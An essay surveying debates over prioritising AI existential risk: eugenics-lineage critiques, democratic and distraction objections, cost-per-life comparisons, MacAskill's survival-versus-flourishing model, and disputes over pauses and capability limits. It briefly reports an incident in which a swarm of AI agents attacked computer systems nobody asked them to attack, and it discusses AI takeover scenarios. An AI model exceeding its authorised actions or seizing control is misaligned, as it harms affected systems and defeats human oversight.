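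In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal (2025) summarises a paper in which Gebru and Torres argue that the discriminatory attitudes of early twentieth-century eugenics survive in the modern movements. Eugenicists of that time tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children, and some of them also developed transhumanism. As evidence that the attitudes survive, Gebru and Torres cite the movements' preoccupation with IQ, offensive statements by leading figures, and support for Charles Murray, whose work they regard as scientific racism. They add that billionaires who share the movements' vision have given them tens of billions of dollars, which helped to start the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any intellectual task.

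Torres says that people who fear AGI and people who want it as soon as possible imagine much the same future, in which humans become digital, live forever and colonise space. In Torres's view, the two groups differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, says that the movement uses the language of safety to evade accountability.

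Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. The label explains some of the field's history, but the origin of a belief doesn't show whether it is true. Somebody can reject all seven ideologies the label covers and still fear an AI catastrophe for the sake of her own children. The history is more relevant to trust. If some of the people who calculate the value of the future also rank human beings by intelligence, others have good reason to check whose interests those calculations leave out.

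Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on history. Engineers test a product against its intended use. They know, for example, what load a bridge has to carry. A system that is supposed to do everything has no such specification, so Gebru and Torres conclude that nobody can design adequate tests for it. They want researchers to build systems with a well-defined purpose instead. Many people who fear extinction would welcome that. They could also join Gebru and Torres in supporting a ban on building AGI, though for different reasons, and in opposing a company that promises to build it safely.

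### Who chose this priority?

Cremer and Kemp, who study existential risk themselves, object in *Democratising Risk* (2024) that a small and unusual group has defined it for everyone else. They say the dominant outlook, which they call the techno-utopian approach, combines transhumanism, the total view and a strong form of longtermism. In a survey they cite, only 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make acts right or wrong, and fewer still would accept the total view. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent of the 760 members who responded were men. Most of the field works in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and a disproportionate share of its money comes from millionaires and billionaires.

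Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that none of this shows the techno-utopian approach is wrong. But they think it is risky to rely on one rare moral view when the conclusions affect everybody. For example, many people would call it a success if people lived sustainably and as equals for a billion years without much new technology, but on Bostrom's definition that would be an existential catastrophe.

The same values can influence which remedies people propose. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord names AI as the biggest existential risk of the next hundred years. Cremer and Kemp complain that he nonetheless recommends research into safe AGI rather than delaying or stopping AGI. Someone who places little value on what AGI might bring would find it odd to build it at all. Cremer and Kemp also think the field's methods lead it to prioritise AI over climate change because it is easier to imagine a machine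 killing everyone, even though there is far more data on the climate. They propose studying what could kill everyone separately from what kind of future would be best, and letting ordinary citizens deliberate about which risks are worth taking.

They accept that most people would agree on avoiding extinction, so their objection is much stronger against the broad idea of existential risk than against work to stop AI from killing everyone. Judging by the surveys of Americans, a democratic process might fund that work without making it a top priority.

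A democratic decision might not put the global poor first either. Rich democracies spend well under 1 per cent of their national income on foreign aid, so a critic who wants the money to go to malaria nets can't rely on voters to agree. A defender of longtermism can also reply that future generations can't vote, so a decision by everyone now alive may still be unfair to them. The democratic objection is most persuasive when a government would use taxes or coercion to act on a view that few people hold. It is less persuasive against a private donor, although one rich enough to fund most of a research field can set its agenda without asking anybody.

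### Does extinction talk draw attention away?

A 2023 *Nature* editorial made the distraction claim in its headline, which urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, notes that the subject had by then reached the White House and Downing Street, so the claim covers more than public opinion. It could mean that the public worries less about present harms, that journalists cover them less, or that governments and donors spend less on them.

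The best evidence concerns the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines, with a short text under each, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. (ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results.)

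Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years, and how much they would matter. In the third experiment, they rated AI as much more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and immediate harms as much more likely, but rated both as mattering about equally.

The headlines about extinction did make people more worried about extinction. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If these worries displaced others, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. This is what reading about extinction did to them:

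| Question about immediate harms | Experiment | Change | Statistically significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI cause them? (1–5) | First | +0.18 | Yes |
| Can AI cause them? (1–5) | Third | +0.12 | No |
| How likely are they? (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | No |
| How likely are they? (1–10) | Third | +0.07 | No |
| How much would they matter? (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | Narrowly no |
| How much would they matter? (1–10) | Third | +0.11 | No |

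The correction accounts for the number of hypotheses tested, since some results will look significant by chance when there are many tests. Only the fall of 0.42 points supports the distraction claim, and it did not appear again in the larger third experiment, which Hoes and Gilardi ran partly to check the earlier results. The other five changes are in the opposite direction, though most are too small to mean much. If anything, people who read that AI might kill everyone seem slightly more likely to believe it can also do ordinary damage.

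The experiments fit the claim of the essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* fairly well for individual readers. But the experiments measured people's answers just after they read a few headlines, and years of coverage might have a different effect. The rating scales also allowed people to say they were very worried about everything, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and parliaments have limited time.

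*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the finding as evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim, and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. Suppose a regulator has 100 staff who investigate discrimination by AI systems. The government could hire another 20 people to work on extinction risk without taking anyone off discrimination cases, but moving 20 of the existing staff would cut the discrimination work by a fifth. We can't learn from a survey of the public whether new hiring or reassignment is more common.

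Critics argue that talk of extinction creates hype, which attracts investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) doubts part of this account, suggesting that ChatGPT caused the AI boom and that the boom led more people to worry about extinction. It concedes that executives can distract from present harms when they resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves, as can anyone who talks only about future systems and plays down current ones.

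Campaigners on extinction may attract less attention than their critics fear. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships and mental health, and that warnings about extinction have not produced a lasting public movement. Someone who wants strict rules for AI companies because she fears extinction may therefore do best to talk about present harms. Rules on disclosure and liability could help reduce both those harms and the risk of extinction.

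### What does a life cost?

The complaint about opportunity cost comes from a very different way of thinking. Gebru recalls in the Truthdig discussion that she disliked effective altruism as soon as she heard of it, because using data to give money away efficiently seemed abstract and remote from the people around her. Comparing causes by cost per life saved could also count against her own. A campaign against biased hiring software may right a serious wrong without saving anyone's life, so a donor who cares only about saving lives cheaply would fund bed nets before that campaign or AI safety.

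This comparison leaves out future generations and counts only the 8.2 billion people now alive. If the donor's $1 billion lowers the chance of extinction by one in 10,000, each expected life saved costs about $1,200. If it lowers the chance by only one in a million, each costs about $122,000. GiveWell, a non-profit that looks for the most cost-effective charities, has in recent years put the cost of saving a life through its top choices at roughly $3,000 to $5,500. AI safety would therefore save lives for less than these charities do if it had the larger effect, but for far more if it had the smaller one.

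At $5,000 a life, the price assumed in the earlier examples, the break-even point is a reduction in risk of about 0.0024 percentage points. How hard that is to achieve depends on the initial risk. If AI has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, the money has to remove about one two-thousandth of the risk. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, it has to remove about one forty-first, which would be hard to do with $1 billion.

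Malaria charities mostly save young children, who might live another 60 years, while the average person alive today has about 40 years left. If we count years of life instead of lives, AI safety must be 1.5 times as effective to match them, and the break-even point rises to about 0.0037 points. The evidence is also much better for bed nets, which researchers have tested in randomised trials. If a donor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that her money has the larger effect and that it otherwise does nothing, saving one life in expectation costs about $12,000, and she should buy nets. At 50 per cent, the cost is about $2,400, and she should fund AI safety.

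Gregory Lewis made an early estimate of this kind in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018), which counts only the benefits to people already alive. He put the average cost of reducing existential risk in general at about $9,200 per year of life saved, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000. That average is roughly a hundred times what the best health charities spend to save a year of life, but less than Britain's health service has long been willing to pay for a year of good health. On Lewis's numbers, reducing the risk is a reasonable way for a rich country to spend money on its own citizens, but a bad choice for a donor who would otherwise fund bed nets.

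### What should a government pay?

When US agencies decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, they value each expected life saved at more than $10 million. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that if the government applied the same test to catastrophes from nuclear war, pandemics and AI, it would spend far more on preventing them, even if it counted only Americans alive today. They describe a package of measures that they think would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and cut existential risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

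If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the package would save 340,000 of the 340 million Americans in expectation, at about $1.2 million each. That easily passes the government's test. Counting everyone in the world, it would save about 8.2 million lives at about $49,000 each, but that is still around ten times what it costs to save a life through GiveWell's top charities.

The table shows how wide the gap between the two tests is.

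| $1 billion lowers extinction risk by | Cost per life, worldwide | Cost per American life | Better than the best health charities? | Passes the US test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | $1,200 | $29,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.001 points | $12,000 | $290,000 | No | Yes |
| 0.0001 points | $122,000 | $2.9 million | No | Yes |
| 0.00001 points | $1.2 million | $29 million | No | No |

Two people can agree on every number in the middle rows and still disagree about whether AI safety deserves more money, because they are comparing it with different uses of that money. One is thinking of taxes that would otherwise pay for safer American roads, and the other of donations that would otherwise save children in Nigeria. A government that moved money from roads to bed nets would save far more lives still, but few governments see that as their job.

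Shulman and Thornley also have a political reason for preferring this approach. The longtermist argument seems to require extreme sacrifices from people alive now, which democratic governments can't impose. Policies based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis wouldn't require those sacrifices, and Shulman and Thornley think they would reduce existential risk by almost as much. This partly answers Cremer and Kemp, since the analysis uses what living citizens would pay for their own safety and doesn't depend on beliefs about posthumans or distant galaxies.

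In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Chad Jones notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of its GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a risk of death of roughly 0.3 per cent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US output per head. Spread over 20 years, that sum would justify spending around 5 per cent of GDP a year.

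This figure is the most that people should pay to remove the whole risk, but nobody knows how to do that. Jones therefore adds the effectiveness of the spending to his model. In many of his scenarios, the best amount to spend is still at least 1 per cent of GDP a year (about $300 billion for the United States), even if people care nothing about future generations. By the test in the table, one year of such spending is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by about 0.009 percentage points. But if extra money hardly reduces the risk, the best amount falls towards zero.

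### Where the disagreement is moral

For donors who count each present life equally, the dispute is about how much risk $1 billion removes (tractability). New evidence about which safety measures work could change their minds.

People would still disagree even if they knew exactly how effective AI safety work is. Counting future generations favours AI safety if its effects last, while comparing people's claims one at a time, as Curran does, favours the children who need bed nets to protect them from malaria. Giving priority to the worst off also favours these children, because malaria mostly kills children in very poor families, while an AI catastrophe would kill rich and poor alike. If saving one of those children counts for twice as much as saving an average person, AI safety has to save twice as many people for the same money to compete.

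Some people think that rich countries owe the global poor compensation for colonialism or unfair trade. If they are right, part of the money these countries could spend on AI safety is owed to the poor. Spending it on AI safety would be wrong, just as it would be wrong for a company to spend its workers' unpaid wages that way.

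## Should the aim be a better future instead of mere survival?

Critics who put injustice or poverty first want more done for people alive today. William MacAskill, a longtermist, doubts that even people who care about the distant future should concentrate on making sure humanity survives. His essay *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) opens a series from Forethought, the research organisation where he works. In it, he argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives is roughly as important as making survival more likely, because a future without a catastrophe could still be only a small fraction as good as it might have been.

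### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill (2026), in *Supplement*, turns this idea into a simple model, which he developed with the economist Phil Trammell. The expected value of the long-run future is roughly

S × F.

S, for surviving, is the chance that no event by 2100 guarantees a future of almost no value. F, for flourishing, is the average value of the future if humanity survives in this sense. MacAskill and Trammell measure F as a share of the value of the best feasible future, which they place at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future has almost no value if it is within 0.1 percentage points of zero on this scale. They assume that nobody can now change the risks after 2100.

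Suppose S is 0.8 and F is 0.1, which is close to what MacAskill believes. The future is then worth 0.08. Removing all risk of catastrophe this century would raise that to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Raising F to just 0.125 would do as much good, and doubling F would raise the future's value to 0.16, a gain of 0.08.

MacAskill compares the scale of the two problems by how much people would gain from solving each completely. The first four rows of the table use his figures, and the last three apply the same calculation to lower estimates of the chance of survival.

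| S | F | Gain from removing all risk | Gain from a perfect F | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 9,801 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.90 | 361 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 65% | 50% | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.05 | 0.45 | 9 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.08 | 0.18 | 2.3 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.095 | 0.045 | 0.5 |

Flourishing is the larger problem whenever S is greater than F. The result therefore weakens as the risk rises, but only a very pessimistic estimate of survival would reverse it. Someone who shares Irving's estimate of a 50 per cent chance that AI kills everyone, and puts F at 10 per cent, should still think that the problem of flourishing is nine times as large as the problem of survival.

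MacAskill and Trammell also consider which worlds would be saved by preventing a catastrophe. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and will achieve 19 per cent of its potential if it survives. A badly run one has a 38 per cent risk and will achieve 1 per cent. The average risk is 20 per cent and the average F is 10 per cent, as before. But 95 per cent of catastrophes happen in badly run worlds, so a world saved from catastrophe is probably badly run, and the expected F of a saved world is only 1.9 per cent. Preventing catastrophes is therefore about a fifth as valuable as the average F would suggest.

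The correlation could also go the other way. If software could get far more out of existing computers than anyone realises, an AI takeover would be more likely, but a future without a takeover could contain more value. MacAskill and Trammell think the first effect is stronger, but admit that this is debatable.

### Could a wonderful future miss most of what is possible?

The argument depends on F being low. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that F is low in "No Easy Eutopia", an essay in *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025). They define a eutopia as a future with at least 90 per cent of the value of the best feasible one. They contrast it with a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who live almost as they like, with no wars, a restored natural world and very little suffering among animals or digital minds.

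Most people would be delighted with a utopia. But if it stays in one solar system, the total view implies that a galaxy of equally good lives could be billions of times better, even if the people in the utopia never feel that anything is missing. They might also own digital minds as we own software, and leave vast numbers of them much worse off than they could have been. If they instead gave digital minds the vote, these minds could soon outnumber humans and run everything, which would be a disaster on any view that gives special importance to human values.

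A civilisation could also be wrong about what makes a life go well. It might fill the galaxies with minds that feel constant bliss but have no friends and know nothing, or with rich and varied lives that contain far less pleasure than the same resources could have produced. Philosophers disagree about which of these would be an enormous waste.

History gives some support to this worry. Most societies since the invention of farming have contained some grave wrong, such as slavery or the subjugation of women, and often even the victims did not see it as wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse think factory farming may now cancel out most or all of the gains in human well-being.

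They suggest that the value of the future may be more like a product than a sum. As an invented example, suppose five things matter and a civilisation gets each of them 60 per cent right. Averaging the five gives 60 per cent of the possible value, while multiplying them gives about 8 per cent.

A low F has a strange implication, however. MacAskill and Moorhouse define amounts of value using gambles, so that eutopia is more than twice as good as some other future if a 50–50 chance of eutopia or extinction is better than a guarantee of that future. If common-sense utopia is worth 10 per cent of the best feasible future, we should therefore prefer an 11 per cent chance of the best future and an 89 per cent chance of extinction to a guaranteed common-sense utopia. They accept that their view isn't intuitively obvious, and add that choosing such a gamble on everyone's behalf could be wrong even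 if it is the better prospect.

Someone who wouldn't even hope for that gamble has a reason to put F much higher. If she thinks survivors will reach a common-sense utopia worth 80 per cent of the best future, and S is also 80 per cent, the two problems are equally large. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that it is surprisingly hard to construct a plausible moral view on which near-best futures are easy to reach. I find that convincing for the total view, but it should be less convincing to people who reject that view partly because it recommends such gambles.

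### Can anyone do much about it?

A large problem is not a priority if nobody can make progress on it, or if plenty of people are already working on it. MacAskill and Trammell think that survival will attract more and more help, because most people don't want to die. The value that the US government places on its citizens' lives implies that Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 per cent chance that all of them die. Hardly anyone wants as strongly to see distant galaxies put to good use. MacAskill and Trammell guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival.

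They also guess that it is 10 to 100 times harder to improve. A single foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research, but rules about the rights of digital minds or the ownership of space require governments to agree, and many people may oppose AI rights out of self-interest. New fields also take years to become useful, and superintelligence may arrive before they do. But AI safety looked about as hopeless a decade ago, and both men doubted it at the time. They suggest starting with small versions of the later questions, such as who may mine asteroids and what values today's AI systems should have.

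Taken literally, MacAskill and Trammell's guesses put the scale of flourishing at about 100 times that of survival. Even if flourishing is only 10 times as neglected and 100 times harder to improve, work on it would still do 10 times as much good as work on survival. Yet they conclude only that the two kinds of work are at least roughly comparable in value, which is sensible because the tractability figure rests on very little experience. If improving flourishing is another 10 times harder, the advantage disappears.

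### Would the effects last?

Lock-in is an event that fixes some feature of the future for a very long time. Extinction is the clearest example. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, has a strong intuition that little else has such lasting effects. The effects of most actions fade, often within years and almost always over centuries. Preventing extinction at least leaves people alive, but an improvement to a constitution may be forgotten 500 years later.

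MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue in *Beyond existential risk* that this century may be different. According to the summary of their view in Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, values, institutions and the distribution of power could all become permanent, and people now could influence which ones do, when, and whether any do. Advanced AI is the main reason to expect this. Dictatorships have often ended when the dictator died, but a dictator who could live indefinitely, perhaps as a mind running on a computer, would not lose power this way. A commenter on Hutchinson's post added that the first missions to other galaxies could fix the values of whoever lives there afterwards. Hutchinson replied that later, faster ships might overtake them. She had also noted in the post that new technology has often upset the balance of power.

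Ben Millwood, another commenter, questioned whether preventing extinction is special in how long its effects last. He argued that it changes the very long run only if the risk later falls to almost nothing (the time of perils hypothesis). Most people who expect the risk to fall that far cite something like space settlement, which would scatter people too widely for one disaster to reach them all. But distance would protect ideas and social structures in the same way. This is a good reply to anyone who relies on space settlement to make humanity safe, though people could still survive while their customs keep changing, as has happened on Earth.

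Vasco Grilo raised a further difficulty for both kinds of work. Suppose the European Union permanently bans cages for hens. If the ban would otherwise have come ten years later, the campaigners who won it made a difference for only ten years. Likewise, even if an AI company's choice of values becomes permanent, anyone who claims credit for the far future has to show that the company would not have ended up with the same values without them.

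MacAskill and Assadi mainly criticise Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that people should maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. They object that it treats nearly all futures as either close to worthless or close to the best. If many futures lie in between, moving from one of them to a better future can matter as much as avoiding a catastrophe. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* replied that Maxipok may be a useful heuristic even if it is false as a strict principle.

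### The 2025 vote

Effective altruists debated this question during the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* in March 2025, before the essays came out. Users marked on a scale how much they agreed that reducing the chance of "our" extinction is a better use of the next available person or donor than improving the futures in which "we" survive.

*Best of*, the round-up of the week, charts the final vote. Among roughly 80 users whose positions appeared beside their comments, nearly two-thirds leaned against putting extinction prevention first, though commenters may not be typical of all voters. People on the same side often had opposite reasons. Some hoped for a future far better than the default, while others expected the future to contain so much suffering that they saw little point in prolonging it.

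Tremlett (2025), in *Discussion Thread*, leaned towards preventing extinction. He was unconvinced that anyone knows how else to improve the long-run future, and he was uncomfortable about trying, since a vision of the future that seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably look bad to him today. Most moral views favour preventing extinction, and he hadn't seen another proposal with such wide support.

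MacAskill largely shares the second worry. He thinks people should assume they have "almost no idea" what the best feasible futures would look like, and that committing to one vision now would be a great mistake. He proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. It would probably have very low existential risk, room for many moral outlooks and careful ways of making large decisions. This is much less presumptuous than designing a utopia, but it isn't neutral, since someone certain that her religion is true may see no value in keeping open the question of which future is best. Because low existential risk is part of viatopia, much of the work needed to reach it is work on survival.

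A footnote makes the vote even harder to interpret. It defined "our" as all intelligent life that originates on Earth, so if an AI killed every human and went on to build a civilisation, that counted as survival. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher, therefore voted against the statement even though he thinks existential risk from AI deserves the most attention. Another user ignored the footnote because it completely changed the meaning of the question. MacAskill expected that few people who properly understood the statement would agree with it. One critic thought the exercise had little practical use because few projects predictably serve one aim without the other.

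### The 2026 exchange

Tremlett's *Better Futures Highlight Week* (2026) brought the essays back to the forum in April. A month later, Hutchinson wrote that the longtermists she knew now seemed to worry less about everyone dying and more about a small group using AI to seize power.

She suggested some good reasons for the change. Alignment looks more promising than many people expected, because language models understand fairly well what people want. AI has also improved quickly but not overnight, which may give a few people enough time to plan how to control it but leave governments too little time to respond. And the US government is in a worse state than she would have expected, with less respect for the separation of powers. But she suspected that the reasons were partly social, since many allies who don't care about the very distant future find a seizure of power more plausible than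 extinction. She was inclined to give risks other than extinction somewhat more priority than before, but worried she was partly following the crowd.

MacAskill replied that AI safety mostly isn't about extinction, in the sense of Earth-originating life never spreading to the stars. He put the chance of an event by 2100 that prevents this spread at under 1 per cent, because an AI that took over would spread to the stars itself, and if a pandemic killed every human, another technological species would probably evolve. He put the chance of an event by 2100 that meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilisation at over 50 per cent.

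He also expects humans to survive most takeovers, and thinks their chance of surviving one may be 80 per cent or more. Sustaining all of present civilisation would take about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, so it would be enough for a few AIs to have even a slight wish to keep people around. A commenter objected that there are compelling arguments that extinction is the most likely result. Another expected a takeover to kill either fewer than 5 per cent of people or more than 95 per cent.

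MacAskill's two percentages do not imply that the second kind of event matters fifty times as much, because the first destroys everything while the second might change the value of the future only slightly. If the second typically changes that value by 1 per cent, a 50 per cent chance of it puts half a per cent of the future's value at stake, which is half as much as a 1 per cent chance of losing everything. If it typically changes the value by 20 per cent, it puts ten times as much at stake as that chance of losing everything. People also have to know whether their actions will make the future better or worse. MacAskill accepts that cluelessness lowers his figure for events with predictable effects, though not by enough to change his conclusion.

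He then gave some evidence that priorities had shifted. At the Existential Security Summit in February 2026, 16 people ranked nine areas by where they would send a highly capable person. The concentration of human power through AI came first and misaligned, power-seeking AI second. AI's effects on knowledge and decision-making tied for third with governance after AGI, and biological risk came fifth. Space governance, one of the main concerns of *Better Futures*, came last.

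MacAskill attached "massive caveats" to these results, because the sample was tiny and people chose whether to fill in the form. A single survey also can't show that anyone has changed their mind. He estimated that effective altruists and the AI safety community still put 10 to 100 times as much money and labour into AI safety as into preventing an extreme concentration of power.

### How much of this is about words?

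Because Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers more than extinction, a future stuck at 10 per cent of its potential counts as an existential catastrophe, even if everyone in it is happy. On that definition, much of what MacAskill calls work on flourishing is work on existential risk. The table compares the definitions using four invented cases.

| What happens | Do humans die out? | 2025 debate | S and F model | Bostrom's definition |
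|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills everyone and no other civilisation ever develops | Yes | Extinction | Not surviving | Catastrophe |
| AI kills everyone and fills the galaxies with something worthless | Yes | Survival, though users disagreed | Not surviving | Catastrophe |
| AI takes over permanently, spares people and achieves 20% of what is possible | No | Survival | Surviving, low F | Catastrophe |
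| A permanent human dictatorship achieves 5% of what is possible | No | Survival | Surviving, low F | Catastrophe |

Two people who work to prevent an AI takeover could therefore vote on opposite sides in the debate while disagreeing only about the value of what the AI would build, and MacAskill's argument doesn't require either of them to change jobs.

People can still disagree when a measure helps one aim and harms the other. Suppose S is 80 per cent and F is 10 per cent, and putting all advanced AI under a single authority would raise S to 85 per cent but make it more likely that the authority abuses its power forever. In the S and F model, the change is an improvement only if F stays above about 9.4 per cent. Someone who counts only people alive today would give no weight to how good life might be in a million years. She would focus on the extra five percentage points of S, which would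 save about 410 million lives in expectation if failing to survive means that everyone dies.

Donors also face a choice between, for example, funding stockpiles of protective equipment against engineered pandemics and funding research on how to prevent coups carried out with AI. MacAskill accepts that special obligations to people now alive generally favour survival, so they would count in favour of the stockpile. A donor who sets those obligations aside still has to decide whether a coup's effects would last and whether her money would make a coup less likely.

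## How do critics of the aim differ from critics of the strategy?

A donor who funds research on AI coups and one who funds stockpiles against pandemics may want the same future but make different predictions about how to reach it, or they may agree on every prediction but want different things. Evidence about AI can fully settle only the first kind of disagreement, though the two are easy to confuse.

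### A test

A dispute is about the aim if it would continue even after both sides agreed on the probability of catastrophe and on everything each policy would do, including its effect on that probability. Otherwise, it is about the facts or the means.

In an example with invented numbers, a one-year pause in AI development would remove a tenth of the chance that AI kills everyone. During that year, 62 million people would die whom AI-driven medicine could have saved. Anna and Ben both count only people alive today. Anna puts the risk at 20 per cent, so she expects the pause to save 164 million lives and supports it. Ben puts the risk at 1 per cent, so he expects it to save 8.2 million and opposes it. They disagree about a fact, the size of the risk, and would reach the same view of the pause if they settled it.

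Carla shares Anna's values and her estimate of the risk but disagrees with her about strategy. She opposes the pause because she thinks a careless developer would take the lead. Dan and Ben disagree about the aim. Dan counts future generations in full and would support the pause even if the risk were 1 per cent, whereas Ben gives them no weight. They could therefore disagree even if they agreed on every number.

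The test has one awkward case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, regards building something that might kill everyone as wrong in itself. Someone who agrees with him might refuse to launch a dangerous AI even to stop a rival from launching a more dangerous one. Someone who objected to her refusal could share her aim and all her predictions. They would disagree morally about what people may do to prevent a catastrophe, but not about whether preventing it should come first.

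### Ban it, slow it down or build it carefully?

People who want to prevent the same AI catastrophe can disagree sharply about how to do it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. They want a worldwide ban on building it.

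Their colleagues Scher, Abecassis et al. (2025) have drafted such an agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train an AI system. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a powerful type of AI chip, outside a monitored facility. The agreement would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. Scher et al. think a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

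They accept that the agreement would sacrifice some of AI's benefits and create some openings for authoritarian rule, and that governments currently lack the political will to adopt it. But they consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable, and point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against far smaller and less likely disasters.

Dario Amodei's company, Anthropic, builds the kind of system this agreement would ban. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he founded it partly because he thinks the size of the risk depends on the choices developers make. He argues that a careful company can publish safety techniques for others to copy and attract talented staff, which pushes its competitors to match it. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He concedes that it works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field.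 He still thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and the benefits of the technology are great.

Amodei does want to go more slowly, and his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), gave two reasons: AI is increasingly building its own successors, and in the summer of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount the same incident in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. Like Amodei, they treat it as a warning of something much worse, but they want to stop, while he wants to continue with more care.

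Anthropic has since announced some voluntary steps. It postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Häggström had already compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50 when the only safe choice is to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he says that when he heard about the 14-day wait, he realised he should have written 85 km/h instead of 50.

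Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, describes the predictions behind this dispute more precisely in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Amodei seems to think that a slowdown within the United States could make the risk very small. Lifland thinks making the risk that small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and therefore probably requires an international deal. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race.

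If Amodei and Lifland agreed on how long alignment will take and how China would respond, most of their dispute would disappear. Some of it might remain if a pause made extinction less likely but a permanent dictatorship more likely, because they could still disagree about which is worse.

An even narrower dispute is over unilateral pauses. The writer Scott Alexander opposes a campaign focused on persuading AI companies to stop unilaterally, though Mowshowitz notes that Alexander still supports a global pause. Irving (2026) replies in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander overlooks the best version of the idea, in which a company pauses its research on making AI more capable, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes if the pause does not lead others to stop. Predicting whether rivals would follow requires judging how companies behave, which doesn't depend on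 one's view of future generations.

### Agreeing on a limit

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that AI companies adopt common limits on how capable their models may become. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, presents limits on superintelligence as a way to keep people in control, but also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could rise as safety methods improve, and that companies would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each one.

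The company's chief scientist had already suggested perplexity as a measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, and a lower figure is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one in ten chance has a perplexity of about 10.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic to Altman and Brockman's statement four days later. He published Anthropic's figures, offered to work on shared measures, and agreed that AI must not improve itself without human oversight. But he thinks a limit based on perplexity alone would work poorly. Perplexity doesn't measure the abilities that models gain from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, and companies could easily game it. The limit would also push them to rely more on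 reinforcement learning.

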